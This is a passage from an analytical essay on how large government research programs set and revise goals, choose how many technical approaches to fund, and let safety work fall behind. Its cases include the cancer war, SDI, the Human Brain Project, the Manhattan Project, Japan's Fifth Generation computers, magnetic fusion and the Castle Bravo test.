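The hope of a cure by 1976 began with campaigners. An undated memo from about 1969, *Need for a Commission on the Conquest of Cancer*, proposed the date and argued that the kind of planning and money that had put men on the moon could also cure cancer. It conceded that drugs could successfully treat only "4 or 5 minor forms" of the disease. Its suggested members for the commission included Sol Spiegelman, the researcher who compared an all-out effort against cancer to attempting a moon landing without knowing Newton's laws.

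In September 1970, Congress unanimously passed a resolution calling for the conquest of cancer by 1976, in time for the country's 200th birthday, according to *Federal Support of Cancer Research* (McKenzie, 1971). Two months later, a panel of 26 consultants to the Senate recommended spending $1 billion a year by 1976, but it called for conquering cancer only "at the earliest possible date". President Nixon also gave no date in his 1971 *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*, which warned of a wait of "unknown and possibly anguishing duration". The National Cancer Act he signed that December set no deadline for a cure.

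By January 1975 the National Cancer Institute's director, Frank Rauscher, was writing of an "ultimate conquest" and of reducing illness and deaths in the meantime, in an article reprinted in Brawley's *A document in perspective*. The institute reports that its budget grew from $180 million in 1970 to $691 million in 1975. Nobody seems to have announced that the 1976 goal had been dropped. In The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003), the science historian Robert Cook-Deegan said that the promise "was not really sincere".

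By January 1984, when The Cancer Letter published *NCI Committed To 50 Percent Mortality Reduction By 2000*, the institute had committed itself to halving cancer mortality by 2000. In *Progress Against Cancer?* (1986), John Bailar of Harvard and Elaine Smith of the University of Iowa asked how the effort was going. The answer depended heavily on the measure, as these figures from their paper show.

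| Measure | Period | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 1962–82 | 278,562 | 433,795 | +56% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 1962–82 | 151.0 | 188.8 | +25% |
| Deaths per 100,000, age-adjusted | 1962–82 | 170.2 | 185.1 | +9% |
| New cases per 100,000, age-adjusted | 1973–81 | 368.2 | 399.4 | +8% |
| Five-year survival relative to the general population | 1973–78 | 46.8% | 49.2% | +5% |

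Bailar and Smith chose the age-adjusted death rate as the best single measure. They distrusted survival rates because screening can raise them without helping anyone. Suppose doctors diagnose 100 cancers and 50 of the patients die within five years, so five-year survival is 50%. Screening then finds 25 more growths that look like cancer under a microscope but would never have caused harm. The same 50 people die, but survival is now 75 out of 125, or 60%.

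Breast cancer diagnoses jumped in 1974, after the wives of the president and vice president disclosed that they had the disease, but there was no corresponding change in the death rate. Trials of lung cancer screening had also found more cancers and higher survival rates, with little effect on deaths.

The cancer death rate had risen 8% since 1950, but without lung cancer, most of which comes from smoking, it had fallen 13%. Stomach and cervical cancer had also been declining, for reasons that had little to do with treatment. When Bailar and Smith left those out too, the change was less than 1%. They called 35 years of work focused on treatment "a qualified failure", recommended more research on prevention and judged the goal for 2000 unrealistic. They also noticed that the National Cancer Institute set its future goal in terms of mortality but still described its past progress in terms of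 survival.

Vincent DeVita, the institute's director, and David Korn of Stanford replied that deaths in 1982 often reflected treatment given in 1972–75 or earlier, before the new money could have had much effect. Peter Greenwald, who ran the institute's prevention division, said that 18% of the women who died of breast cancer in 1982 had been diagnosed before 1972, according to The Cancer Letter's *DCPC Board Approves New CCOP RFA* (1986). Bailar and Smith answered that most cancer deaths come within two or three years of diagnosis. Breast cancer was the main exception, and it caused only 9% of cancer deaths.

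Deborah del Junco and John Annegers of the University of Texas raised a more difficult objection. Between 1950 and 1980, death rates had fallen in every age group they listed under 50 and risen in every group above it, which a single adjusted rate concealed. Among people aged 30 to 34, the rate fell by 31%, from 25.1 to 17.3 per 100,000. Among those aged 65 to 69, it rose by 21%, from 597.6 to 722.7. Bailar and Smith replied that the change in the older group involved far more deaths, 125 per 100,000 against 8. Whether a death at 32 should count for more than a death at 67 is a question of values that a sponsor has to answer before the results come in.

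Officials at the World Health Organization wrote in support of Bailar and Smith. Between 1960 and 1980, the cancer death rate in 28 developed countries rose by 19% among men and fell by 2% among women, and lung cancer was the main cause of the increase. These figures also suggest that a national death rate is a poor measure of one country's research program.

The American cancer death rate peaked in 1991 and then fell, slowly at first. *Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar, 1997) put the decline at 1% by 1994, while the National Cancer Institute (1997) had earlier calculated a fall of 2.6%. By 2023 the rate was 34% below its peak, and the decline had averted about 4.8 million deaths, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026). The underlying study, *Cancer statistics, 2026*, attributes the decline largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment.

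Bailar and Smith were therefore right about the goal for 2000. The country has still not reached it more than twenty years later, at least measured from the 1991 peak. They were also right about the value of reducing smoking, but their critics had good reason to expect that better treatment would eventually lower the death rate.

The Cancer Letter reported that the institute stopped mentioning the goal well before 2000, after critics accused it of promising too much. The institute was also the lead agency for cancer in Healthy People 2000, which had a far easier target of 130 deaths per 100,000, at most about 3% below the starting rate. Officials declared that target met in 1995.

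The figure of 130 is lower than Bailar and Smith's 185 mostly because it uses a different standard population. Healthy People 2000 adjusted its rates to the younger population of 1940. When the government switched to the population of 2000, the rate for 1999 was 201. A target has to specify the age adjustment, or a statistical revision can appear to change the result.

In February 2003 the institute's new director, Andrew von Eschenbach, announced that it would "eliminate the suffering and death" from cancer by 2015. He reasoned that knowledge of cancer was growing exponentially, much like the number of transistors on a chip. He also said he had not promised to eliminate cancer itself. Cook-Deegan thought that ending the suffering and death would seem to require eliminating cancer, unless doctors had fully effective treatments for every type.

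The National Cancer Institute's advisory board did not discuss director Andrew von Eschenbach's goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015 when he announced it. The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003) reports that when members questioned him in June, he replied that the goal was not unrealistic. In *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach*, he recounts that Senator Arlen Specter later asked what it would take to reach the goal five years sooner. About 596,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015.

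The American Cancer Society, a charity, handled a similar miss much better. In 1996 it set a goal of halving the cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015. It later reported the result on the original measure, a 26% fall, and gave separate figures for men, women and the major cancers (American Cancer Society, 2016). Its next goal was a 40% reduction between 2015 and 2035. It explained that it got this figure by applying the favorable trend among college graduates to the whole population (American Cancer Society, 2019).

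### The Strategic Defense Initiative

President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on March 23, 1983. He asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" and spoke of intercepting Soviet missiles before they reached the United States or its allies. He gave no date or measure of success, and he ordered only an effort to define a research program.

The goal was extremely demanding. The Soviet Union had roughly 10,000 strategic nuclear warheads by the late 1980s. If it had fired all of them by missile, a defense that stopped 99% would still have let about 100 through, enough to destroy most large American cities.

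Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment to examine the idea, with an advisory panel led by Guyford Stever, a former White House science adviser. Stever (2002) recalls in *In War and Peace* that the 1985 report found defenses plausible for limited purposes, such as protecting missile silos or complicating an enemy's plans. The report also found that assured survival of the American population appeared impossible if the Soviets were determined to prevent it. It could not estimate a cost because no design existed.

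Much of the early excitement was about directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and particle beams. Ideally, they would hit a missile in its boost phase, the few minutes when its engines are burning. After that, a single missile can release up to ten warheads and many decoys, so the defense has far more objects to track and destroy. A laser beam travels at the speed of light, but it has to stay focused on a small spot on a moving missile, perhaps thousands of kilometers away, long enough to damage it.

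The American Physical Society convened a group to study these weapons and gave it access to classified work. Its 1987 report found that every candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before it could be seriously considered for missile defense. Hydrogen fluoride chemical lasers needed at least 100 times more power, and ultraviolet excimer lasers needed at least 10,000 times more energy per pulse. The group wrote that even in the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of intensive research to learn enough for an informed decision. SDI's managers called the report unduly pessimistic. Its findings meant that the program lacked the scientific basis for a decision to build such weapons, though the report did not call them impossible.

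In September 1987 the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, approved work on a first phase that relied on rocket-propelled interceptors instead. It was meant to strengthen deterrence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly wanted it to stop about 30% of the warheads in a first Soviet attack. This might discourage an attack on missile silos, because Soviet planners could not know which warheads would get through, but it would not protect cities.

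The new goal was much closer to what the 1985 report had considered plausible, but it is unclear whether technical advice produced the change. Weinberger was pressing for early deployment before the physicists published, and Attorney General Edwin Meese said in January 1987 that deployment would keep future administrations from tampering with the program. Officials also continued to describe the first phase as a step toward Reagan's original aim.

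The smaller system had its own problems. In a second report in 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a first phase might be ready between 1995 and 2000, on optimistic assumptions. But according to Stever, it found no adequate model for developing, testing and maintaining software on the scale of a full missile defense.

In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected SDI toward defending against limited strikes from any source. The planned system would stop up to 200 warheads, about 2% of what Soviet ballistic missiles could then carry. An all-out Soviet attack had become less likely, and officials worried more about an accidental launch or a smaller country with missiles. Iraq was firing Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia that month. In May 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin declared the Star Wars era over. He renamed the SDI office the Ballistic Missile Defense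 Organization and gave first priority to protecting troops from shorter-range missiles.

### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project grew out of work by Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. In a 2009 talk, he said it was possible to build a model of the human brain within ten years. The European Commission chose the project in January 2013 for up to €1 billion in funding over a decade, and work began that October.

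The proposal had two goals: to reconstruct the human brain in a computer from data about its cells and connections, and to build shared databases, computing services and other tools for brain researchers. The simulation attracted most of the public attention, but the proposal did not define a test for it. A model can contain the right number of neurons and still behave nothing like a brain, so a sponsor would have had to specify which measurements of real brains the model must predict.

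The dispute escalated in July 2014, soon after the managers planned to remove research on cognition from the core of the project. More than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter, which eventually had more than 750 signatories. They argued that the project's approach had become too narrow and its governance too closed, asked for an independent review, and threatened a boycott.

The project agreed to mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research center in Germany. The mediators reported in March 2015 and sided with the critics on most points. They found that the project's leaders had raised unrealistic expectations. They recommended restoring work on cognition, changing the governance and concentrating on tools that other researchers could use. The project replaced its three-person executive committee, which included Markram, with a broader leadership.

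Later in 2015 Markram and colleagues published a simulation of a piece of young rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, almost three million times as many. A full simulation of the human brain was therefore still far away, though the result does not show that one is impossible.

When the project ended in September 2023, its organizers counted more than 3,000 papers and 160 digital tools. The project had also produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and an online service called EBRAINS, which still operates, but it had not produced a simulation of a whole human brain. Assessments of the science varied, even inside the project. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part, told *Nature* that the output had become fragmented.

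### Learning or retreat

| Change | Kind | Reason for it | Old goal still reported? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, 1984: from a cure by 1976 to halving deaths by 2000 | Narrowing, postponing | Evidence on smoking, screening and treatment | No, and it had no measure | Mostly learning |
| Cancer, 2003: from halving deaths by 2000 to ending suffering and death by 2015 | Postponing, with a larger aim | General progress in biology | No | Retreat |
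| SDI, 1987: from making missiles obsolete to strengthening deterrence | Narrowing | Technical doubts, and pressure to deploy early | Only as a distant aim | Mixed |
| SDI, 1991: from deterrence to limited strikes | Narrowing | A change in the threat | No | Mostly learning |
| SDI, 1993: a new name and priority for shorter-range missiles | Relabeling, narrowing | A change in the threat | No, but Aspin announced the end of SDI | Mostly learning |
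| Human Brain Project, 2015: from a simulation to research tools | Substituting means for ends | Outside criticism and mediation | No regular measure | Learning, under pressure |

An ambitious new goal can hide a failure to meet the old one. The cancer goal of 2003 was more ambitious than the one before, but it can still be called a retreat because it gave the institute a new deadline twelve years away, with no explanation of why the country had missed the last one.

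The 1991 change to SDI deserves a better score, even though world events prompted it rather than research, because a sponsor should want a defense program to respond when the threat changes. But such a change is not evidence in favor of the technology, and it should be logged separately so that nobody later credits the program with solving the original problem.

The Human Brain Project is the hardest case to judge. The tools were part of the original plan, so its defenders can fairly say that the managers dropped one goal and kept another. But the tools were partly a means to the simulation, and counting them does not measure whether anyone understands the brain better. The mediators' reasons were sound, and they were available before the money was committed, since many neuroscientists had criticized the plan from the start.

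### The case for changing goals

Defenders of these programs argue that good research involves revising goals, because nobody knows at the outset exactly what is possible. A manager who ignores new findings to protect an old promise wastes money. Spending the rest of the Human Brain Project's budget on a simulation that most of the field considered premature would have been worse than changing the goal. Keeping a bad measure can also do harm. For example, a cancer agency determined to reach 50% survival could do so by diagnosing more harmless growths.

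Another defense is that a goal can be useful even if nobody reaches it. After missing its goal for reducing the cancer death rate, the American Cancer Society argued that the best goals are ambitious about what renewed effort might achieve, but not so unrealistic that they paralyze people. The death rate fell half as much as the society had aimed for, which still meant many fewer deaths. It is harder to show that the goal caused the fall, because smoking was already declining when the society set it.

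Cook-Deegan distinguished between types of ambitious goals in his comments to The Cancer Letter. Some are basic scientific questions, like the unsolved problems David Hilbert listed for mathematicians in 1900. Others are engineering targets just beyond current technology, which he thought had worked well in computing and arguably in mapping the human genome. Eliminating cancer deaths fit neither type because it depended on medical care and behavior as well as science. He thought missing such a goal damages an agency's credibility and political influence.

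These are good arguments for letting managers change a goal, but they don't justify doing it quietly. The main difficulty is political, because an agency that publishes a missed target may lose funding to one that set no target, and its managers know this. A charity like the American Cancer Society can be more candid than an agency that has to ask Congress for its budget every year.

The sponsor can reduce that pressure by agreeing at the start which findings would justify a change, and by giving the decision to someone who does not run the program. It can also require managers to keep reporting the original measure until the original target date, even if the goal changes. The National Cancer Institute would then have had to publish one more number each year until 2000.

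## Deciding how many technical approaches to fund

A program can fail because its sponsors chose the wrong technical approach, even if they never change its goal. Sponsors usually make that choice early, when they know least about each option. If they fund several approaches in parallel, they can choose later, but they spend more at the start.

### Nelson's argument

Richard Nelson studied this problem in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. RAND's economists thought the Air Force specified too much of each new weapon before anyone had built any of it. Nelson pointed out that early estimates of cost and performance are notoriously poor, so a sponsor who carefully compares paper designs can still pick the wrong one. Early work is also cheap compared with full development, and a sponsor can therefore save money by starting several designs and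 choosing after seeing how they perform. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) recommends this mainly when the sponsor wants a large advance, does not know which design is best, and can build prototypes for a small share of the total cost.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) works through a fighter aircraft example from Nelson's 1961 paper on the subject. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Flight tests then show whether the design is good (a 40% chance) or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes a good design if it has one and otherwise a poor one. The last column adds $1 million for every month the work takes.

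| Prototypes | Chance of at least one good design | Average cost ($ million) | Average time (months) | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 64% | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 78% | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 87% | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 92% | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

The second prototype pays for itself even if finishing sooner has no value. It costs $10 million, but it cuts the chance of having to finish a poor design by 24 percentage points, which saves $12 million on average. The third saves only $7.2 million, so it is worth building only if the Air Force is in a hurry.

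Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one at a time and stopping at the first good one. With a limit of three, this costs only $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. Building three at once is then better only if each month of delay costs more than about $540,000. In separate calculations, Scherer found that splitting the trials into two rounds was much more profitable than running them all at once, but that a third or fourth round added little. Working in rounds is even more attractive if researchers learn from each failure.

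*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that Nelson also thought a sponsor should do more background research before starting development if time was not very important. In the fighter example, even a poor design eventually flies, but a program facing scientific uncertainty may find that none of its designs work.

### Independent routes and shared premises

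Suppose a sponsor funds five approaches, each with a 20% chance of working. If the approaches are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one works is about 67%.

Suppose all five routes depend on the same premise, which has a 50% chance of being false. If each route has a 40% chance of working when the premise is true, its overall chance is still 20%. But if the premise is false, they all fail. The chance that at least one works is therefore 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 46%, and adding more routes can't raise it above 50%.

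| Routes, each with a 20% chance | Success if independent | Success if all share the premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | just under 50% |

If success is worth $40 billion and each route costs $1 billion, a sponsor should fund ten independent routes. The tenth raises the chance of success by 2.7 percentage points, which is worth about $1.07 billion. If the routes all depend on the shared premise, the sponsor should stop at five.

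A shared premise also affects which routes to choose. If four routes share the premise, the chance that at least one works is 43.5%, and adding a fifth of the same kind raises this to 46.1%. Adding a route that does not need the premise instead raises it to 46.3%, even if that route has only a 5% chance of working. A review panel that ranks proposals one by one would reject that route, because it is only a quarter as likely to work as each of the others.

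People who share a premise often don't notice it. A reviewer can ask each team what discovery would end its work and check whether the answers are the same.

### The Manhattan Project's routes to bomb material

Nelson illustrated his argument with the atomic bomb project. In the spring of 1942 its leaders had five candidate methods for making bomb material. Three would separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, pumping it through porous barriers (gaseous diffusion), or bending beams of uranium atoms with magnets. The other two would make plutonium in reactors that used graphite or heavy water. Scherer reports that each of the five methods was expected to cost about $100 million.

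James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the work, wrote to Vannevar Bush that all five methods looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays might make some of them six months or a year slower than others. Anyone who dropped some of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Lenfle also quotes the blunter rule of General Leslie Groves, who took over the project that September: if one method was good and another looked promising, the Army should build both, because time mattered more than money.

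The early rankings were unreliable, as Nelson would have expected. In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two favorites for separating uranium. By November 1942 the engineers could not make it work, and the project canceled the centrifuge production plant. Thermal diffusion, which uses a temperature difference to separate uranium, had looked so unpromising that the project left it to the Navy.

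By the spring of 1944 neither of the remaining plants was enriching uranium enough. In June Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested using the Navy's method, thermal diffusion, for a first, slight enrichment and feeding the product into the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. By April 1945 uranium was passing through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. Lenfle concludes that managers who treat parallel approaches purely as a race can miss chances to combine them.

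The project also spent very unequal amounts on its options. At Los Alamos, most of the bomb designers worked on the gun design, a small group studied implosion, and an even smaller one studied the hydrogen bomb. The implosion group cost little, and its work saved the plutonium bomb when the gun design failed. The sponsor in Nelson's analysis narrows the options while work is still cheap, but for the factories Groves took several methods to full-size plants, which is hard to justify outside a war.

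All five methods shared the premise that enough uranium-235 or plutonium would explode, but by 1942 physicists had good reason to believe it. If a shared premise is 95% certain and each of five routes has a 20% chance of success, at least one succeeds 66% of the time, almost as often as if the routes were independent. The methods also had different weaknesses. Uranium-235 was fairly well understood but very hard to separate, while plutonium was easy to separate chemically but almost nothing was known about it as a material.

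### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and set up a research institute for it, ICOT, whose staff came mostly from the country's computer manufacturers. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers.

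ICOT chose to build everything around logic programming. A logic program consists of facts and rules, such as "the parent of a parent is a grandparent", instead of a list of steps for the computer to carry out. The computer answers a question by searching for a proof. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes this kind of inference as the core of all future computing with knowledge.

The planners had good reasons to choose logic programming. Haridi and Sundström recall in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* that the project aimed to build both software that could reason with knowledge, for which planners expected growing demand in the 1990s, and parallel computers fast enough to run it. Logic programming seemed to connect the two, because different processors can follow different branches of a proof at the same time. It was also a new field, which suited a government that wanted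 to break IBM's hold on computing, as Tokyo Weekender notes.

The engineers first built workstations called personal sequential inference machines, with hardware designed for logic programs. By 1992 they had five models of a parallel inference machine, built by different manufacturers, the largest with 512 processors. All five depended on the premise that logic programming was worth building special computers for, so the program's approaches were less varied than the number of manufacturers suggested.

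Ordinary microprocessors undermined that premise. Their makers sold millions and could afford to improve them every year or two, and general-purpose workstations with good software were soon running logic programs at least as fast as the special hardware. American companies that sold computers built for Lisp, another language popular in AI research, had the same problem in the late 1980s. The Japanese planners' mistake was a common one, but they had a clear warning by the time they began the final stage in 1989. After 1992, a two-year follow-on project moved ICOT's language onto ordinary Unix computers, and the institute closed in March 1995, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*.

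Defenders of the project say it was long-term research and critics judge it as a failed product. It trained engineers, advanced the theory of parallel logic programming and gave its software away. One researcher who had believed in the approach told a workshop at the end of the project that it had met its goals of building a useful, integrated system and raising Japan's standing. But he conceded that supporters had hoped to show beyond doubt within ten years that logic programming was superior. ICOT could have tested that claim much earlier by running the same problems each year on its own machines and on the best commercial computer it could buy, then publishing the results.

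### The Special Virus Cancer Program

The National Cancer Institute began a special program on leukemia viruses in 1964 and later widened it to other cancers. Its premise was plausible because researchers had already found viruses that caused cancer in chickens, mice and cats. If a virus also caused a common human cancer, a vaccine might prevent it.

By 1973 so many scientists were complaining about the program that the institute's advisory board appointed a nine-member committee under the geneticist Norton Zinder to review it. The committee reported in March 1974, and The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* gives its findings in detail.

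The program was spending $42 million a year through 131 contracts, or about $320,000 each, while the institute's ordinary virology grants averaged $70,000. These figures are not strictly comparable, since some contracts paid for animals and supplies that other laboratories used. But only a small part of the field received the money. The scientists who reviewed contracts generally held generous ones themselves, and new reviewers tended to get them. Until June 1973, contractors often sat on the panel that reviewed their own work. Renewal was almost automatic, which the committee blamed in part for the poor quality of some of the research. The program seemed "to have become an end in itself" because its targets had become vague while its budget grew.

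The committee wanted the institute to end every existing contract within three years, let anyone compete for the money, and fill more than half of each review group with outsiders. The program's managers replied that the only basic issue was whether contracts were the best way to support the work, according to the Cancer History Project (1974).

Zinder's committee accepted the program's premise. It thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers, said that most scientists agreed, and found the level of spending appropriate. Fairer competition would have improved the research on viruses, but the institute would still not have known whether to spend so much on it. A sponsor needs a separate review, with members from rival fields, to decide that.

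The program did help produce important discoveries. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore independently found reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that some viruses use to copy their genes into a cell's DNA. Baltimore worked with a mouse virus that the National Cancer Institute had helped supply. In 1976 a group including Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus showed that the cancer gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal chicken cell. This suggested that human cancers could arise from damage to a person's own genes, without a virus. Ordinary grants also paid for much of this research, so it is hard to say how much credit the program deserves.

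The premise was partly right. Viruses cause roughly a tenth of cancers worldwide, and vaccines now prevent some of them. But the most important of these viruses, hepatitis B and human papillomavirus, are not the type the program had concentrated on.

### Magnetic fusion and the mirror machine

Magnetic fusion uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons, until the nuclei fuse. The leading device is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber. Soviet scientists announced a breakthrough with it in 1968, and most other countries then adopted the design. Its main American rival in the 1970s was the mirror machine, a straight tube with strong magnets at each end that reflect escaping particles back inside.

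In September 1980 Congress passed the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, which set goals of a large engineering device by 1990 and an operating demonstration power plant at the turn of the century. The act declared that progress was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers" and called for doubling the budget within seven years. The Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980).

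To prevent lock-in, the act also directed the department to fund alternatives well enough that each new machine could use the best concept then available. But Congress never appropriated the promised increases. GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983) reported that the 1983 budget of $466 million was 24% below the level envisioned in the act. Mirror research had fallen at least three years behind tokamaks, and other concepts were further behind. GAO warned that the department might be "prematurely committing itself" to the tokamak.

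The government also made the mistake of starting to build a large mirror machine before it had results from a smaller one. In 1977 it approved $11 million for a small experiment to test an improved design, the tandem mirror. Construction of the much larger Mirror Fusion Test Facility began the same year, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion*. When the small experiment went well, the engineers had to redesign the large machine substantially. They finished it in February 1986 at a cost of $372 million, and the department shut it down before anyone had used it.

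Accounts differ on why the department closed the machine. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reported that it did so in favor of more promising tokamaks. The Office of Technology Assessment, in *Alternate Concepts for Fusion Energy* (1995), blamed the budget but also noted that smaller mirror experiments had given disappointing results during the last two years of construction. Running the machine would have cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and the money already spent could not be recovered, so closing it may have been sensible by 1986. Even so, the country had paid for a full-size test and learned nothing from it about whether mirrors work.

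Smaller projects fared little better. One company built a $14 million device for a concept called the field-reversed configuration. Soon after the device was complete, the department dropped the $3 million a year it had planned for experiments. In its budget request for 1993, the department acknowledged that a lack of money had made it narrow the program to the tokamak too early. The United States had no demonstration plant by 2000.

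### How a program gets locked in

Lock-in had different causes in these programs, and they call for different remedies.

Hardware bought early is the most visible thing that ties a program to one approach. A large machine needs staff, suppliers and a schedule, all of which depend on the approach it was designed for. ICOT's engineers could improve their inference machines, but they could hardly recommend abandoning them. A sponsor can delay large purchases until a small experiment has produced results, and use standard equipment where possible. Hardware alone does not protect an approach, since the mirror machine's sponsor was willing to abandon it.

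Finding independent reviewers is harder. The people who know most about an approach usually work on it, and a program that funds most of a field leaves few independent experts. Even honest experts may favor their own approach, since scientists tend to choose a field because they believe in it. Reviewers from a neighboring field will miss some technical details, but they are more likely to ask whether the work is worth doing.

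Contracts can also commit a program to a single approach. A grant usually supports a scientist's own idea, while a contract pays for work the agency has specified. If the agency's staff believe in one approach, they will write contracts for it, and researchers with other ideas will have nothing to apply for. Zinder's committee still wanted to keep some central funding, because nobody would win an ordinary grant for supplying standard viruses and test animals to other laboratories.

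Budget cuts can lock a program into one approach without anyone deciding to narrow it. Suppose the leading approach gets $60 million of a $100 million budget and the alternatives share $40 million. If the budget falls by 24% and managers protect the leading approach's funding, the alternatives drop to $16 million, a cut of 60%. The leading approach then produces most of the new results, which makes it look even better at the next review. The Office of Technology Assessment made this point about fusion, suggesting that other concepts might have performed worse for lack of follow-through rather than lack of potential.

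### When to concentrate

Funding parallel approaches can also spread money and people too thinly. Suppose one fully funded route has a 40% chance of success. If the sponsor splits the money between two independent routes and each then has a 15% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 28%. Splitting is better only if each half-funded route has more than about a 22.5% chance. Many projects fall below that level when they lose half their budget, because an unfinished reactor is useless and a small team may lack an essential specialist.

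The Office of Technology Assessment's *Starpower* (1987) estimated that a first experiment on a new fusion concept cost a few million dollars or less, while a reactor-scale experiment cost hundreds of millions. No country could afford to test every concept at full size. At the time, only tokamaks could come close to the conditions inside a reactor, so physicists had to use them to study those conditions. Concentrating on tokamaks was therefore a defensible way to learn about fusion in general, but a less defensible way to choose a power plant design.

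Scarce talent can be a stronger reason than scarce money to fund fewer approaches, because a government can't quickly train more experts. When the plutonium gun failed, Oppenheimer moved much of Los Alamos onto implosion within two weeks. By then the uranium gun needed only engineering. RAND's researchers found that the benefit of adding parallel trials usually fell quickly after the third or fourth.

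These arguments for concentrating funding apply much less to cheap early studies than to expensive work. The fusion program saved $3 million a year on the field-reversed experiment, well under 1% of the program's 1983 budget. A sponsor that can afford only one large machine can usually also afford a few small teams working on other approaches.

### Signs of lock-in

An outside reviewer can check for lock-in without being able to judge which approach is best.

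| Sign | What to check | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| The funded routes would all fail for the same reason | Ask each team separately what finding would end its work | Fifth Generation |
| Most reviewers have a stake in the approach | Count how many receive program money, or have in the last few years | Special Virus Cancer Program |
| Funding almost never stops | Compare the renewal rate with that of ordinary grants | Special Virus Cancer Program |
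| Alternatives end without a test | For each canceled project, look for the result that justified ending it | Magnetic fusion |
| Nobody compares the approach with outside technology | Ask for a recent test against the best commercial or foreign product | Fifth Generation |
| The sponsor orders a large machine before the small one has reported | Put the purchase and test dates side by side | Magnetic fusion |

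None of these signs proves that the managers have chosen badly. A high renewal rate may mean the projects are good, and alternatives sometimes deserve to lose their funding. Reviewers should be more concerned if several signs appear together and the managers cannot name a result that led them to narrow the program. They should also ask how hard it would be to restart an abandoned approach, since rebuilding a team that has broken up may take years.

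## Keeping safety work in step with the program

A program can choose a good technical approach and still injure people. Making a technology safe takes its own research, which often starts later and has fewer supporters than the work of making it function.

### Why safety work falls behind

When the science is immature, nobody has measured the hazard. Engineers can choose a safe distance between a chemical plant and a town because earlier plants have leaked and burned. The first machine of a new kind has no accident record, so its managers have to rely on a model that nobody has checked against a real accident.

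Deadlines also put safety staff at a disadvantage, because a manager can show the sponsor a reactor finished on time but not a leak that was prevented. Secrecy keeps out the scientists and neighbors most likely to object. Often one agency both builds the technology and judges whether it is safe enough, so its officials make trouble for themselves if they find a problem. The people at risk may be villagers or fishermen who have no say in the program and don't know it exists.

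### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, four years after Truman's order to pursue the hydrogen bomb, the United States tested a new version at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed under a United Nations trusteeship. Its solid fuel, lithium deuteride, made it practical to carry such a bomb by airplane. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers expected a yield of five to six megatons, but the device released 15.

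About 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6. A neutron that hits lithium-6 produces tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium. The designers expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute little. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium, tritium and a free neutron, so the fuel made far more tritium than they had calculated.

Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history based on the test's official records, disagree with most accounts, which blame this mistake for the harm that followed. They worked for Los Alamos and a Defense Department agency, so they had some reason to defend the task force that ran the test, but they cite documents from before the explosion. Two weeks before the test, the designers had told the task force that the yield could be as high as 15 megatons. The task force used the maximum yield to plan the protection of its own people, and William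 Ogle, who commanded its scientific group, had kept the aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion.

The planners' more serious error was to assume that debris that rose into the stratosphere would stay there until most of its radioactivity had decayed. They therefore expected dangerous fallout only from a 15-mile-wide column below the stratosphere. Their main evidence was the 1952 hydrogen bomb test, after which survey teams had found very little fallout. But those teams had accounted for only about 5% of the debris. Nobody knew where the rest was, and the planners assumed it had not come down.

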